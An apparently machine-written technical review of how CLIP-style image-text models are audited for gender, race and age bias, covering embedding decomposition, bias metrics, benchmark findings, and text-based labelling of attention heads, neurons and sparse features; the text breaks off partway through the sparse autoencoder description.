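# Auditing CLIP-style models for social bias through text-labelled heads, neurons and directions

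## How CLIP works and how bias in it is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), introduced by OpenAI in 2021, is a neural network that turns images and text into vectors (lists of numbers), which can be compared to measure how well a picture and a phrase match. CLIP-style models sort photographs, run image search and process images for many chatbots. They learn from images and captions on the internet, and they can treat photographs of men and women, or of younger and older people, differently.

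Researchers first studied such differences by comparing a model's outputs across groups. A second approach examines the network's internal parts. Because images and text share one vector space, a researcher can give a single part of the image encoder a text label, which consists of the words closest to its output. An auditor can then disable the parts whose labels concern gender, race or age and check whether the difference between groups shrinks. Most of the direct evidence on this approach dates from 2025 and 2026.

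### Matching images with captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the first CLIP models on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each model has an image encoder, which maps an image to a vector, and a text encoder, which maps a caption to a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings, and the space they share is called the joint space.

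CLIP is trained on batches of N image-caption pairs. The model compares every image in a batch with every caption. Of these N² comparisons, N are real pairings and the other N² − N are wrong ones. Each training step adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairings and lower that of the wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had to match its own caption better than 32,767 others. This method is called contrastive training, and CLIP and similar models are called contrastive vision-language models.

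The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Writing E(I) for the embedding of image I and T(t) for that of text t:

cos(I, t) = E(I)·T(t) / (|E(I)| × |T(t)|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their lengths make no difference.

Any visual cue that helps to pick the right caption lowers the training loss. If captions containing "nurse" accompany photographs of women more often than photographs of men, a woman's face is evidence for "nurse", just as a hospital ward is. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) describes social bias in these models as a case of spurious correlation, in which a model learns an association from things that happen to occur together in its training data.

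To classify a photograph of someone in a white coat, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse", embeds the photograph and both captions, and picks the caption with the higher cosine similarity to the photograph. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no training examples for the task. Suppose the similarities are 0.24 for "doctor" and 0.26 for "nurse". The model multiplies them by a learned scale factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities. At the cap, the scaled values are 24 and 26, which become 12% for doctor and 88% for nurse. Because a difference of 0.02 in similarity produces a gap of 76 percentage points, a small contribution from one part of the network can decide the answer.

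CLIP's results also depend on how the captions are worded. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, Radford and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label, and by another 3.5 points by averaging 80 such templates. A bias score therefore describes a model used with a particular set of captions.

In text-to-image retrieval, the user gives one caption, such as "a photo of a doctor", and the model ranks a collection of photographs by their similarity to it. Classification instead compares several captions for one photograph, so a bias can affect one task without affecting the other. For example, if part of the network lowers the score of every woman's photograph by the same amount for "doctor" and for "nurse", classification between the two doesn't change, but women rank lower in the search results for both.

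### An image embedding is a sum

Most studies of CLIP's internals examine versions whose image encoder is a vision transformer. This network cuts the image into patches (256 in ViT-L/14, a large model that several audits use) and gives each patch a vector. An extra vector, the class token, collects information about the whole image.

The tokens then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel. Each head gathers information from the patches and adds a vector to the class token's running total. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately and adds the result. After the last layer, a matrix P projects the class token into the joint space.

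Since every step adds to a running total, the final embedding is a sum. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote it out in a form equivalent to this:

E(I) = P z₀ + Σ c(l, h) + Σ m(l)

Here z₀ is the class token's starting value, c(l, h) is the contribution of head h in layer l, and m(l) is the contribution of the MLP in layer l, each already multiplied by P. A head's contribution is a sum over the patches of each patch's vector, multiplied by the head's attention weight for that patch and by a learned matrix. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads, so the first sum has 384 terms.

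Every term is a vector in the joint space, with the same number of entries as a caption's embedding. That is what allows a comparison between one head and a piece of text. The dot product also distributes over addition:

E(I)·T(t) = (P z₀)·T(t) + Σ c(l, h)·T(t) + Σ m(l)·T(t)

In the example above, "nurse" scores 0.02 higher than "doctor". The formula splits that difference exactly into contributions from each head and each MLP, some of which may be negative. A head that adds a lot to the "nurse" score for photographs of women but little for photographs of men is an obvious candidate for a source of gender bias.

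The comparison is always possible but may not be meaningful, because training pushes only the total towards the right caption, not each term. Gandelsman and colleagues found some heads whose outputs track one property, such as colour or shape, and others with no clear role.

Many CLIP implementations also rescale the class token just before the projection, using its own mean and standard deviation, so the output is no longer a simple sum. In the appendix to *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman and colleagues recover the sum by recording the mean and standard deviation as the model runs, including the multiplication in P, and dividing the constant part equally among the attention terms.

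A more serious restriction is that the sum shows only direct effects. A head in layer 21 adds to the final total, but its output also feeds into layers 22 and 23 and may change what they add. The formula counts this indirect influence in the terms for those later layers.

### Components, and what happens when one is removed

A component, in this literature, can be any of four things:

- An **attention head** is one of the c(l, h) terms above.
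- A **neuron** is a single unit inside an MLP layer. It adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the unit responds to the image.
- A **sparse feature** is a unit of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a vector as a few active units out of thousands.
- A **direction** is a vector in the joint space that a researcher takes to stand for a concept. It need not correspond to any piece of the network.

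Directions often come straight from the text encoder. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) averages the embeddings of five texts, including "Woman", "Feminine face" and "She", to get its "female" direction.

Researchers find out whether a component affects the model's answers by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative and running the test again. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of images. The results can differ because a head may add much the same vector to every image. Zero ablation removes that constant too and can shift all predictions at once, whereas mean ablation keeps it and removes only what varies from image to image. The choice may matter little in practice, since *Debiasing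 CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between the two in its experiments.

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average across images, to find which terms of the sum matter. In ViT-L/14, ablating the direct contributions of all the MLPs lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. When they ablated the attention layers in order, starting from the first, accuracy also changed little until they reached the last four layers. Later audits have therefore concentrated on those four layers, which contain 64 heads.

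An ablation needs a random control, meaning the same operation on randomly chosen components. Gandelsman and colleagues' experiment on Waterbirds, a test set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, shows why. CLIP tends to mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. When the researchers ablated the heads whose labels concerned places, ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst-affected combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. But ablating ten random heads also raised it, to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. Without the control, the whole 25-point gain would have been attributed to choosing heads by their labels. Yasser and colleagues use a stricter control, drawing the random heads from the same layers as the heads being tested and repeating the draw ten times.

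### Measures of bias

Bias here means a measured difference in a model's outputs between groups. Whether the difference is a harm is a further question.

Suppose a model must label 100 photographs of male doctors and 100 of female doctors as either "doctor" or "nurse". The bracketed numbers are the counts expected if the predictions did not depend on gender.

| | Predicted doctor | Predicted nurse |
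|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 60 (45) | 40 (55) |
| Female doctors | 30 (45) | 70 (55) |

The accuracy gap is the difference between the groups' shares of correct answers, here 30 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy is the share of correct answers in the group where the model does worst, here 30%.

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) reports the gap with its sign, so readers can see which group does better on each occupation. Yeo and colleagues instead average the gap's absolute size over occupations, which hides the direction.

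Cramér's V measures how strongly the predictions depend on group, from 0 (no dependence) to 1. It starts from the chi-squared statistic: for each cell of the table, square the difference between the observed and expected counts, divide by the expected count, and add up the results. Every cell above is off by 15, so

χ² = 225/45 + 225/55 + 225/45 + 225/55 ≈ 18.2

V = √(χ² / (N × (min(G, K) − 1))) = √(18.2 / 200) ≈ 0.30

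where N is the number of photographs, G the number of groups and K the number of predicted classes.

V can measure differences that an accuracy gap does not. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women correctly, but labels the other 40 men "scientist" and the other 40 women "nurse". The accuracy gap is zero and V is 0.63. However, V doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. A model that labelled nearly all men and women "nurse" would have a V close to zero, so a fall in V is weak evidence of less bias unless accuracy stays high.

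Chance alone also raises V above zero, by an amount that depends on the size of the table. With 200 photographs and two possible predictions, V averages about 0.06 by chance. If the predictions spread over twenty classes, it averages about 0.3, as much as the real dependence in the example. Yasser and colleagues, whose model chooses among 42 occupations, run a significance test for each occupation alongside V and require at least 20 images per group.

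For retrieval the usual measure is MaxSkew. Geyik and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search*, set it out for ranked lists of job candidates. A group's skew is the logarithm of its share of the top K results divided by its target share, and MaxSkew is the largest skew of any group. If a search for "a photo of a doctor" returns 70 men in the top 100 and the target is 50, then

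MaxSkew = ln(0.7 / 0.5) ≈ 0.34

Papers often multiply this score by 100 and report it as 34. Men exceed their target by 40% in this example, so the 34 is not the percentage excess. With two groups and equal targets, the highest possible score is ln 2, reported as 69.

MaxSkew depends heavily on K. Ten images drawn at random from a large, evenly balanced pool score about 0.21 on average, because an exact five-five split is uncommon. A thousand images drawn the same way score about 0.02. Yeo and colleagues report MaxSkew at 10 for one dataset and at 1,000 for another, and the same value is much stronger evidence of bias at 1,000.

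The number of groups also affects the score. Howard and colleagues score twelve combinations of race and gender on the top twelve images. With equal targets, each combination's target is one image, so one extra image for a combination doubles its share and gives a score of 0.69. Auditors usually use equal shares as the target, but they could use the make-up of the image collection or of the profession and get a different score from the same search results.

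### The datasets and their group labels

Five collections of images recur in this work.

- **FACET**: Gustafson and colleagues had trained annotators label 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs with 52 classes, mostly occupations and pastimes, and with perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone. They left race out on purpose.
- **FairFace**: Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, collected 108,501 face images with labels for gender, age group and seven race groups, in roughly balanced numbers by race.
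- **CelebA**: Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, gathered about 200,000 images of 10,000 celebrities, for which a labelling company marked 40 attributes, including "Male" and "Young".
- **GenderBias-VL**: Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenderBias-VL*, used image generators to make 5,924 pairs of pictures covering 177 occupations, each pair showing much the same scene with the worker's gender changed.
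- **SocialCounterfactuals**: Howard and colleagues generated about 171,000 image-text pairs in sets that keep the occupation and vary race, gender and physical characteristics two at a time.

In the photographic sets, these labels mostly record what an annotator perceived, and hardly any record how the person identifies. For FairFace, three crowd workers judged each face. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on the majority labels and rechecked the images where its predictions differed from those labels. The generated images do not show real people, so their labels are the attributes requested in the prompts.

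Annotators perceived 67% of the people in FACET's photographs as more stereotypically male and 21% as more stereotypically female, and placed only 95 people outside the gender binary. A head's average output over these photographs is therefore closer to its typical output for men than for women. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with this average, so every photograph, including those of women, gets a vector that leans male.

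Generated pairs avoid the imbalance and hold the background nearly constant, which makes it easier to attribute a changed prediction to gender. But Xiao and colleagues kept a pair only if a CLIP model classified both pictures as the gender specified in the prompt, and Howard and colleagues likewise dropped sets in which CLIP could not detect the intended attributes in enough of the images. Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of CLIP on the GenderBias-VL images, and all three classified gender correctly 99% of the time, as expected after such a filter. An audit on these images measures how CLIP treats people whose gender it can classify easily, and the results may not apply to people whose appearance is more ambiguous.

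## What tests of CLIP's outputs have found

OpenAI's own researchers ran some of the earliest bias tests on CLIP. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had the ViT-L/14 model classify 10,000 FairFace portraits using 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined one of FairFace's seven race groups with a gender. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

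The model gave 4.9% of the portraits a non-human label. It gave 16.5% of the men a crime-related label, against 9.8% of the women. The rates by race were:

| FairFace group | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
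| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Black people received the non-human labels far more often than any other group. The crime column is harder to interpret. A portrait gets the label "criminal" only if that label scores higher than all the others, including the correct one. If the East Asian labels score very high on portraits of East Asian people, few of those portraits will get the label "criminal", even if that label scores as high on them as on portraits of other groups.

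The choice of labels also affected the results by age. People under 20 were the most likely to receive an insulting label until Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child", without changing the model. The share of 10-to-19-year-olds with a crime-related or non-human label then fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share for people in their thirties hardly changed.

In another test, Agarwal and colleagues compared photographs of members of Congress with 300 occupations and recorded every label above a probability threshold. At a threshold of 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men, which a test that records only the top label would have missed.

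Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, tested CLIP as an image search engine. They took captions from two photo collections, MS-COCO and Flickr30K, and removed the gender, so that "a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet". Among the top ten results for each query, they counted the images that showed only men and those that showed only women, and computed

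bias = (men − women) / (men + women)

The average was 0.26 on 1,000 MS-COCO images, which Wang and colleagues equate to about 6.4 images of men in every ten. On Flickr30K, the average was 0.36, or nearly seven in ten.

As with MaxSkew under equal targets, a score may be high partly because the collection contains more men. Wang and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. Using Google Images results for 100 occupations, they compared CLIP's average similarity between each occupation's name and the pictures of men with its average for the pictures of women. The two differed by 0.011 on average. At CLIP's maximum scale factor, a difference of that size roughly triples a label's odds relative to a competing label.

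### Race, age and newer models

Later audits found large racial gaps too, but the size of the gaps depends heavily on the test images. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, ran a similar crime test on CLIP and on OpenCLIP, a family of open models trained on the public LAION datasets. They used about 11,000 FairFace portraits and a second set, PATA, which shows people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. Their score is the gap between two groups' rates divided by the smaller rate, so rates of 12% and 8% give 0.5. (They call it Max Skew, but it is not the logarithmic MaxSkew of retrieval studies.)

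On FairFace, all six models had a larger racial gap than gender gap in crime labels. CLIP ViT-L/14 had a racial score of 5.28, meaning that in an average pair of groups, one received the label about six times as often as the other. The smaller ViT-B/32 scored 1.81. On PATA the order reversed, with the larger model scoring 1.54 and the smaller one 3.59. These results therefore don't show which of the two models is more racially biased.

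The score also depends on how rare a label is. The large OpenCLIP model trained on two billion pairs gave a crime label to only 3% of FairFace portraits, compared with 13% for CLIP ViT-L/14, but its gender score was more than ten times as high (2.65 compared with 0.23). When a label is that rare, a difference of one or two percentage points between groups produces a high ratio.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, studied the effect of the test images more systematically by measuring how evenly 29 OpenCLIP models found the right captions for photographs of men and women, both over a whole dataset and within clusters of similar images. The ranking of the models by gender bias on watermarked photographs resembled the overall ranking (a rank correlation of 0.59), but the ranking on sports photographs was unrelated to it (−0.01). The model with the fourth-lowest bias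 overall had the highest on photographs of guitars. Some of this variation is probably noise, since a cluster could contain as few as 100 images. Still, an internal audit that explains a model's bias on one dataset may not explain it on another.

More training data doesn't reliably reduce social bias. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared SigLIP models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion examples. SigLIP is a variant of CLIP that scores each image-caption pair separately instead of against the rest of the batch. Training on more examples narrowed the differences in accuracy between groups but did not weaken the association between gender and occupation. These results are compatible because a model can become more accurate for everyone while its remaining errors still follow stereotypes.

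Larger models do not reliably fix bias either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models. The rank correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 on ImageNet but 0.48 on a CelebA test of bias from a single attribute. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently related to worst-group accuracy than model size was.

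There is less evidence on age. Al Sahili and colleagues tested only race and gender, and the 2021 figures for teenagers are weak evidence because adding one label halved them.

### How much the training data explains

In 2025, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. The choice of dataset predicted how biased a model's embeddings were. Datasets that developers had filtered with sophisticated methods to improve performance tended to produce more bias.

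Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, looked inside a single dataset. They had a copy with 376 million of its image-text pairs, and labelled the people in it as follows:

1. An object detector drew a box around each person. After the researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, about 200 million people in 108 million images remained.
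2. Three multimodal language models labelled the perceived gender in a sample of 3 million boxes. The researchers kept 100,000 of these, nearly all with the same label from all three models.
3. They trained a classifier on that subset and used it to label the whole dataset. They built a second classifier for perceived race in a similar way.

The gender classifier agreed with human labels 95% of the time on one outside dataset and 90% on FACET. Race labels were much less certain. On 648 images, agreement between the classifier and two human annotators was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was barely higher, at 0.65.

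Men made up 42% of the people in the boxes and women 35%, with the rest unclear or mixed. Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. Compared with their share of the dataset, men appeared 57% more often with these words, Black people 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern about three times as often. White people appeared 22% less often. Agarwal and colleagues found a different order, with white faces receiving the most crime labels. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI trained its CLIP on other data and the competing labels affected Agarwal and colleagues' test. But counts like these don't directly show how a model will behave.

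For gender, Girrbach and colleagues measured the connection. They took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client", that occur at least 100 times in the captions. For each word they calculated the share of women among the images that had the word in the caption and showed only men or only women. They then measured the bias of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M for the same word c:

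d(c) = (average similarity of c to images of women − average similarity to images of men) / standard deviation of the similarities

A straight line fitted to these points explained between 57% and 71% of the word-to-word variation in the model's bias. The fit was best when the test images came from LAION itself, and the pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The pattern was weaker for words from *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), an audit based on retrieving faces for loaded terms. Many of those words are general adjectives that often occur in captions without people.

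Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as 60–70% of gender bias being predictable from the data. The percentage refers to differences in bias between words, not to the total amount of bias. If a model doubled every imbalance in its training data, the line would fit just as well, so the result doesn't show whether CLIP amplifies what it learns. The researchers also didn't retrain a model on rebalanced data, which would directly test whether the data causes the bias. For race, their results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with non-white people.

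### CLIP as a judge of image generators

Developers of image generators often use CLIP to check whether a picture matches its prompt. The usual measure, CLIPScore, is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the two, so any bias in those similarities carries over into the evaluation.

*Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) compared CLIPScores for pictures of male and female medical professionals. For the prompt "doctor", pictures of men scored 0.02 higher on average than pictures of women. For "nurse", the same pictures of men scored 0.061 lower than those of women. An image generator that produces equal numbers of male and female doctors will therefore average 0.01 less than one that produces only men, even if every picture is equally good. The paper found that a generator producing only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced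 one. A developer who chooses the model with the best CLIPScore could therefore choose the more stereotyped one.

They also found a partial remedy. They compared each picture with both "male doctor" and "female doctor", rather than with "doctor", and kept the higher score. The result then stayed roughly constant whatever the mix of men and women.

Bias carries over less predictably when developers train a further model on top of CLIP. Ramos and colleagues built image captioning and question-answering systems on their 29 models. They compared bias before and after this additional training in 28 combinations of measure, task and attribute, and found no consistent relationship. The training had made the models' embeddings more alike, which may have erased the differences between them.

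### Bias in the text encoder

All of these results depend on two encoders, but most text-labelled audits examine only the image encoder. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) tested each encoder separately with association tests, which measure, for example, whether "male" lies closer to "career" and "female" to "family" than the reverse. In the image embeddings, they found a significant association between gender and career. In the text embeddings, the significant associations involved race or linked gender with science. The association between gender and science ran in opposite directions in the two encoders, although the image result was not significant.

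Wang and colleagues reduced the gender imbalance in search results by deleting the 100 image-embedding dimensions most closely related to gender and the same 100 dimensions from the text embeddings. Zhang and colleagues argue that this method is unreliable because the dimensions that carry bias in images often differ from those that carry it in text. Ghate and colleagues likewise found that bias between social groups depended heavily on whether a test used images, text or both.

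Some multilingual models allow a more direct comparison because they keep CLIP's image encoder and replace only the text encoder. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested one such model, NLLB-CLIP, and two others, and reported more gender bias than in English-only versions. The paper's text and tables give different figures for individual scores, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But NLLB-CLIP's scores differ widely from those of the CLIP model with the same image encoder, and that difference must come from the text side.

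The formula for splitting up a similarity score shows how the image and text encoders can produce a bias together. Suppose one attention head adds a vector g to the embedding of every photograph of a man and −g to that of every photograph of a woman. If T("doctor") is the text embedding of "doctor", the head contributes g·T("doctor") to the "doctor" score for men and −g·T("doctor") for women. Both contributions are zero if T("doctor") is at right angles to g. If g·T("doctor") is positive, the head raises the score for men and lowers it for women, even though its output depends only on gender.

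A different head could produce the same gap by responding more strongly to a white coat when a man wears it. An output test can measure the gap's size and which group it affects, but it would give the same results in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out what each head responds to.

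## How heads, neurons and sparse features are given text labels

A large model has hundreds of attention heads and tens of thousands of neurons, too many for a researcher to label each one by looking through thousands of images. Automatic labelling methods compare each component's output with the embeddings of candidate texts and keep the best matches.

### Attention heads: TextSpan

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt presented the TextSpan algorithm in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. It describes a head by the texts that account for most of the variation in its output:

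1. Run the model on many images and record the head's contribution c to each image's embedding.
2. Embed a list of candidate texts, and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space the head's outputs cover.
3. Take the dot product of every text with every output. For each text, calculate how much its dot products vary across the images, and choose the text with the highest variance.
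4. Remove the chosen text's direction t from every output, replacing c with c − (c·t / |t|²) t. Do the same to the other text vectors.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list has the desired length.

Suppose a head outputs vectors with only two entries. The first depends on the gender of the person in the photograph, and the second on whether the photograph was taken indoors. The top row shows the head's outputs for four photographs, and the other rows show the dot products of those outputs with three candidate texts.

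| | Woman indoors (3, 1) | Woman outdoors (3, −1) | Man indoors (−3, 1) | Man outdoors (−3, −1) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a woman" (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 9 |
| "a photo of a nurse" (0.8, 0.6) | 3 | 1.8 | −1.8 | −3 | 6.12 |
| "a photo taken indoors" (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

TextSpan chooses "a photo of a woman" first. Removing that direction sets the first entry of every vector to zero, so the outputs become (0, 1) or (0, −1) and the "nurse" vector shrinks to (0, 0.6). The variances are now 0.36 for "nurse" and 1 for "indoors", so TextSpan chooses "indoors" second. Together, the two texts account for all the variation in the head's output.

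"Nurse" had the second-highest variance at the start but isn't on the list, because it overlaps with "woman". Yet the head adds 3 or 1.8 to the "nurse" score for the photographs of women and subtracts the same amounts for those of men. An auditor therefore can't assume that a head has no effect on how the model classifies an occupation just because that occupation isn't on the list.

Reversing a vector doesn't change the variance along it, so if the list included "a photo of a man" at (−1, 0), it would tie with "a photo of a woman". The first text therefore identifies what the head's output varies with, but not which group gets the larger values. A constant has no variance, so the head's labels would also stay the same if it added the same extra vector to every image.

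The quantity that TextSpan tries to maximise, for a set of texts T and K images, is

V(T) = (1/K) Σ |Proj_T(c_k − c_avg)|²

where c_avg is the head's average output and Proj_T keeps the part of a vector that the texts in T can express. Choosing one text at a time does not guarantee the best possible set, but there is no formula that gives the best set directly.

### What TextSpan found

The researchers applied TextSpan to the 64 heads in the last four layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 model. They used 3,498 candidate sentences written by ChatGPT. These are the first three texts for five of the heads:

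| Layer and head | First three texts | Role the researchers named |
|---|---|---|
| 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Minimalist white backdrop" | Colours |
| 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", "Photo taken in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil" | Geographical locations |
| 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" | Counting |
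| 21, head 2 | "A photo of a woman", "A photo of a man", "Energetic children" | None |
| 20, head 0 | "Picture taken in Hungary", "Image taken in New England", "Futuristic technological concept" | None |

A person decides what the texts returned by TextSpan have in common. For head 2 in layer 21, the next two texts are "An image with dogs" and "A picture of a baby". One reader could reasonably call it a gender head and another a head for kinds of living things. The numbering also applies only to this model. OpenAI trained its own ViT-L/14 separately, so head 2 in layer 21 may do something else there.

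Many heads have no obvious role. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* gives three possible reasons: the head may not correspond to any coherent property, the list may lack the right text, or several heads may have a clear role only in combination.

To check the descriptions, the researchers replaced each head's output with the part its chosen texts could express, and replaced the direct contributions of all other layers with their averages. With 60 texts per head, the model scored 72.77% on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% originally, so 60 texts capture most of what a head contributes to recognising objects. The test is weaker evidence about the first few texts, which people read when they name a head.

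As a second, visual check, the researchers calculated how much each image patch contributed to a head's match with a given text. For a location head and the text "Photo taken in Paris, France", the patches that contributed most showed the Eiffel Tower. An auditor could use the same method to see whether a "woman" label depends on a face, a hairstyle or clothing.

### Neurons that respond to social categories

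The idea that single units in CLIP respond to social categories comes from an earlier study at OpenAI. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP models with a convolutional image encoder instead of a vision transformer. They chose labels by hand, after looking at three kinds of evidence for each neuron:

- photographs that activated it most strongly
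- synthetic images that they had optimised to activate it
- English words that activated it when shown as pictures of text.

In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, 76% were judged interpretable, 18% responsive to several unrelated things, and 6% uninterpretable.

Some neurons responded to people who presented as a particular gender and to concepts associated with that gender. Others responded to age. Ethnicity mostly appeared in neurons for regions of the world, which responded to a region's place names, architecture and clothing, and to the faces of its most common ethnic group. Goh and colleagues estimated that about 4% of neurons were regional.

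The neuron labelled "East Africa" shows how a label based on the strongest responses can mislead. It responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium-strength responses, which are far more common, were mostly about ethnicity. This is probably because every photograph of a person gives some weak evidence about the region, while flags are rare. "Ethnicity" would be the more useful label for an audit of how CLIP treats ordinary photographs of people. Heads that TextSpan labels with place names may be similar, since a text such as "Picture taken in Rwanda" could match faces as well as landscapes.

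Several neurons responded to both a social group and something negative. Goh and colleagues found one that responded to pictures of the words "Terrorism" and "Attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the study, reports another that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. A neuron like that could help explain why CLIP gave Black people so many non-human labels in Agarwal and colleagues' test. But they tested a different CLIP model, and a neuron's response to both kinds of image doesn't show that it changes the final label.

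Goh and colleagues also pointed out that a neuron for a sensitive topic does not necessarily make a model prejudiced. Their example was a "toxic" neuron that responded to hate speech and might help CLIP match hateful images with captions that refute them.

A model may still represent a topic even if it has no neuron for it. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often tell when one of their own photographs was taken in San Francisco, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suggested that the model stores this information as a direction across many neurons or in some more complex form. The same could be true of race or age.

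### Describing a neuron by its effect through later layers

Hand labelling is slow, and a neuron's response to images doesn't show what the neuron contributes to the model's output. In vision transformers, measuring a neuron's direct contribution reveals little, because the direct contributions of the MLP layers, which contain the neurons, hardly change from image to image. Ablating a neuron often reveals little too, because other neurons encode the same concept and compensate for its removal.

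Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured a neuron's effect through the attention heads in later layers. Many neurons act on the image patches, and later heads carry that information from the patches to the class token. The effect of one neuron on the embedding of image I is

φ(I) = Σ p_i(I) × a_i(I) × (P W w)

with the sum running over all patches i and all heads in later layers. Here p_i is the neuron's activation on patch i, and a_i is the attention weight that a later head gives to that patch. The vector w is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to a patch, W is the head's learned matrix, and P projects the result into the joint space. The part in brackets doesn't depend on the image. A picture only determines how strongly the neuron responds and which patches the later heads use.

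In a ViT-B/32 model, each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Each neuron's effects also lay close to a single line in the joint space. The researchers could therefore replace φ(I) with a fixed direction r, multiplied by a number that depends on the image, plus a constant, and ImageNet accuracy hardly changed.

They then wrote r as a weighted sum of text embeddings:

r ≈ γ₁T(t₁) + γ₂T(t₂) + … + γₘT(tₘ)

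At each step, the algorithm adds the text that best matches what is still missing from the sum. A negative weight means that the neuron pushes the embedding away from that text. About 128 texts per neuron brought the model close to its original accuracy, and the top four served as the description.

This method leaves out a neuron's effects on other neurons and on which patches later heads attend to.

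### Why one neuron has several meanings

The descriptions often mixed unrelated things. For one neuron, the top four words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images it affected most showed both cars and boats. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, which it can do if each concept involves several neurons and each neuron takes part in several concepts. This rarely causes confusion as long as the concepts that share a neuron seldom appear together, since other neurons can distinguish a yacht from a cabriolet. Some concepts that share a neuron have a more superficial link. Goh and colleagues found a neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, though they couldn't rule out coincidence.

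Shared neurons do cause errors. Gandelsman and colleagues picked the neurons that most affected CLIP's choice between two classes, such as "dog" and "deer", and collected words from those neurons' descriptions. A language model then wrote scenes that combined a dog with those words, and an image generator drew them. CLIP classified about 23% of these dog pictures as deer, compared with less than 1% when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, CLIP misclassified between 5% and 8% of the pictures, compared with at most about 1% for random neurons.

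Polysemantic neurons complicate bias audits. If a neuron responds to both women and kitchens, ablating it removes both signals, so any resulting change in how the model classifies photographs of women could come from losing either one.

### Sparse features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector a, such as an image embedding, and processes it in three steps:

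1. **Encode:** multiply a by a learned matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, for example 6,144 numbers from an embedding of 768.
2. **Keep few active:** set most of the numbers to zero. The rest form a vector z, in which each entry is the activation of one sparse feature.
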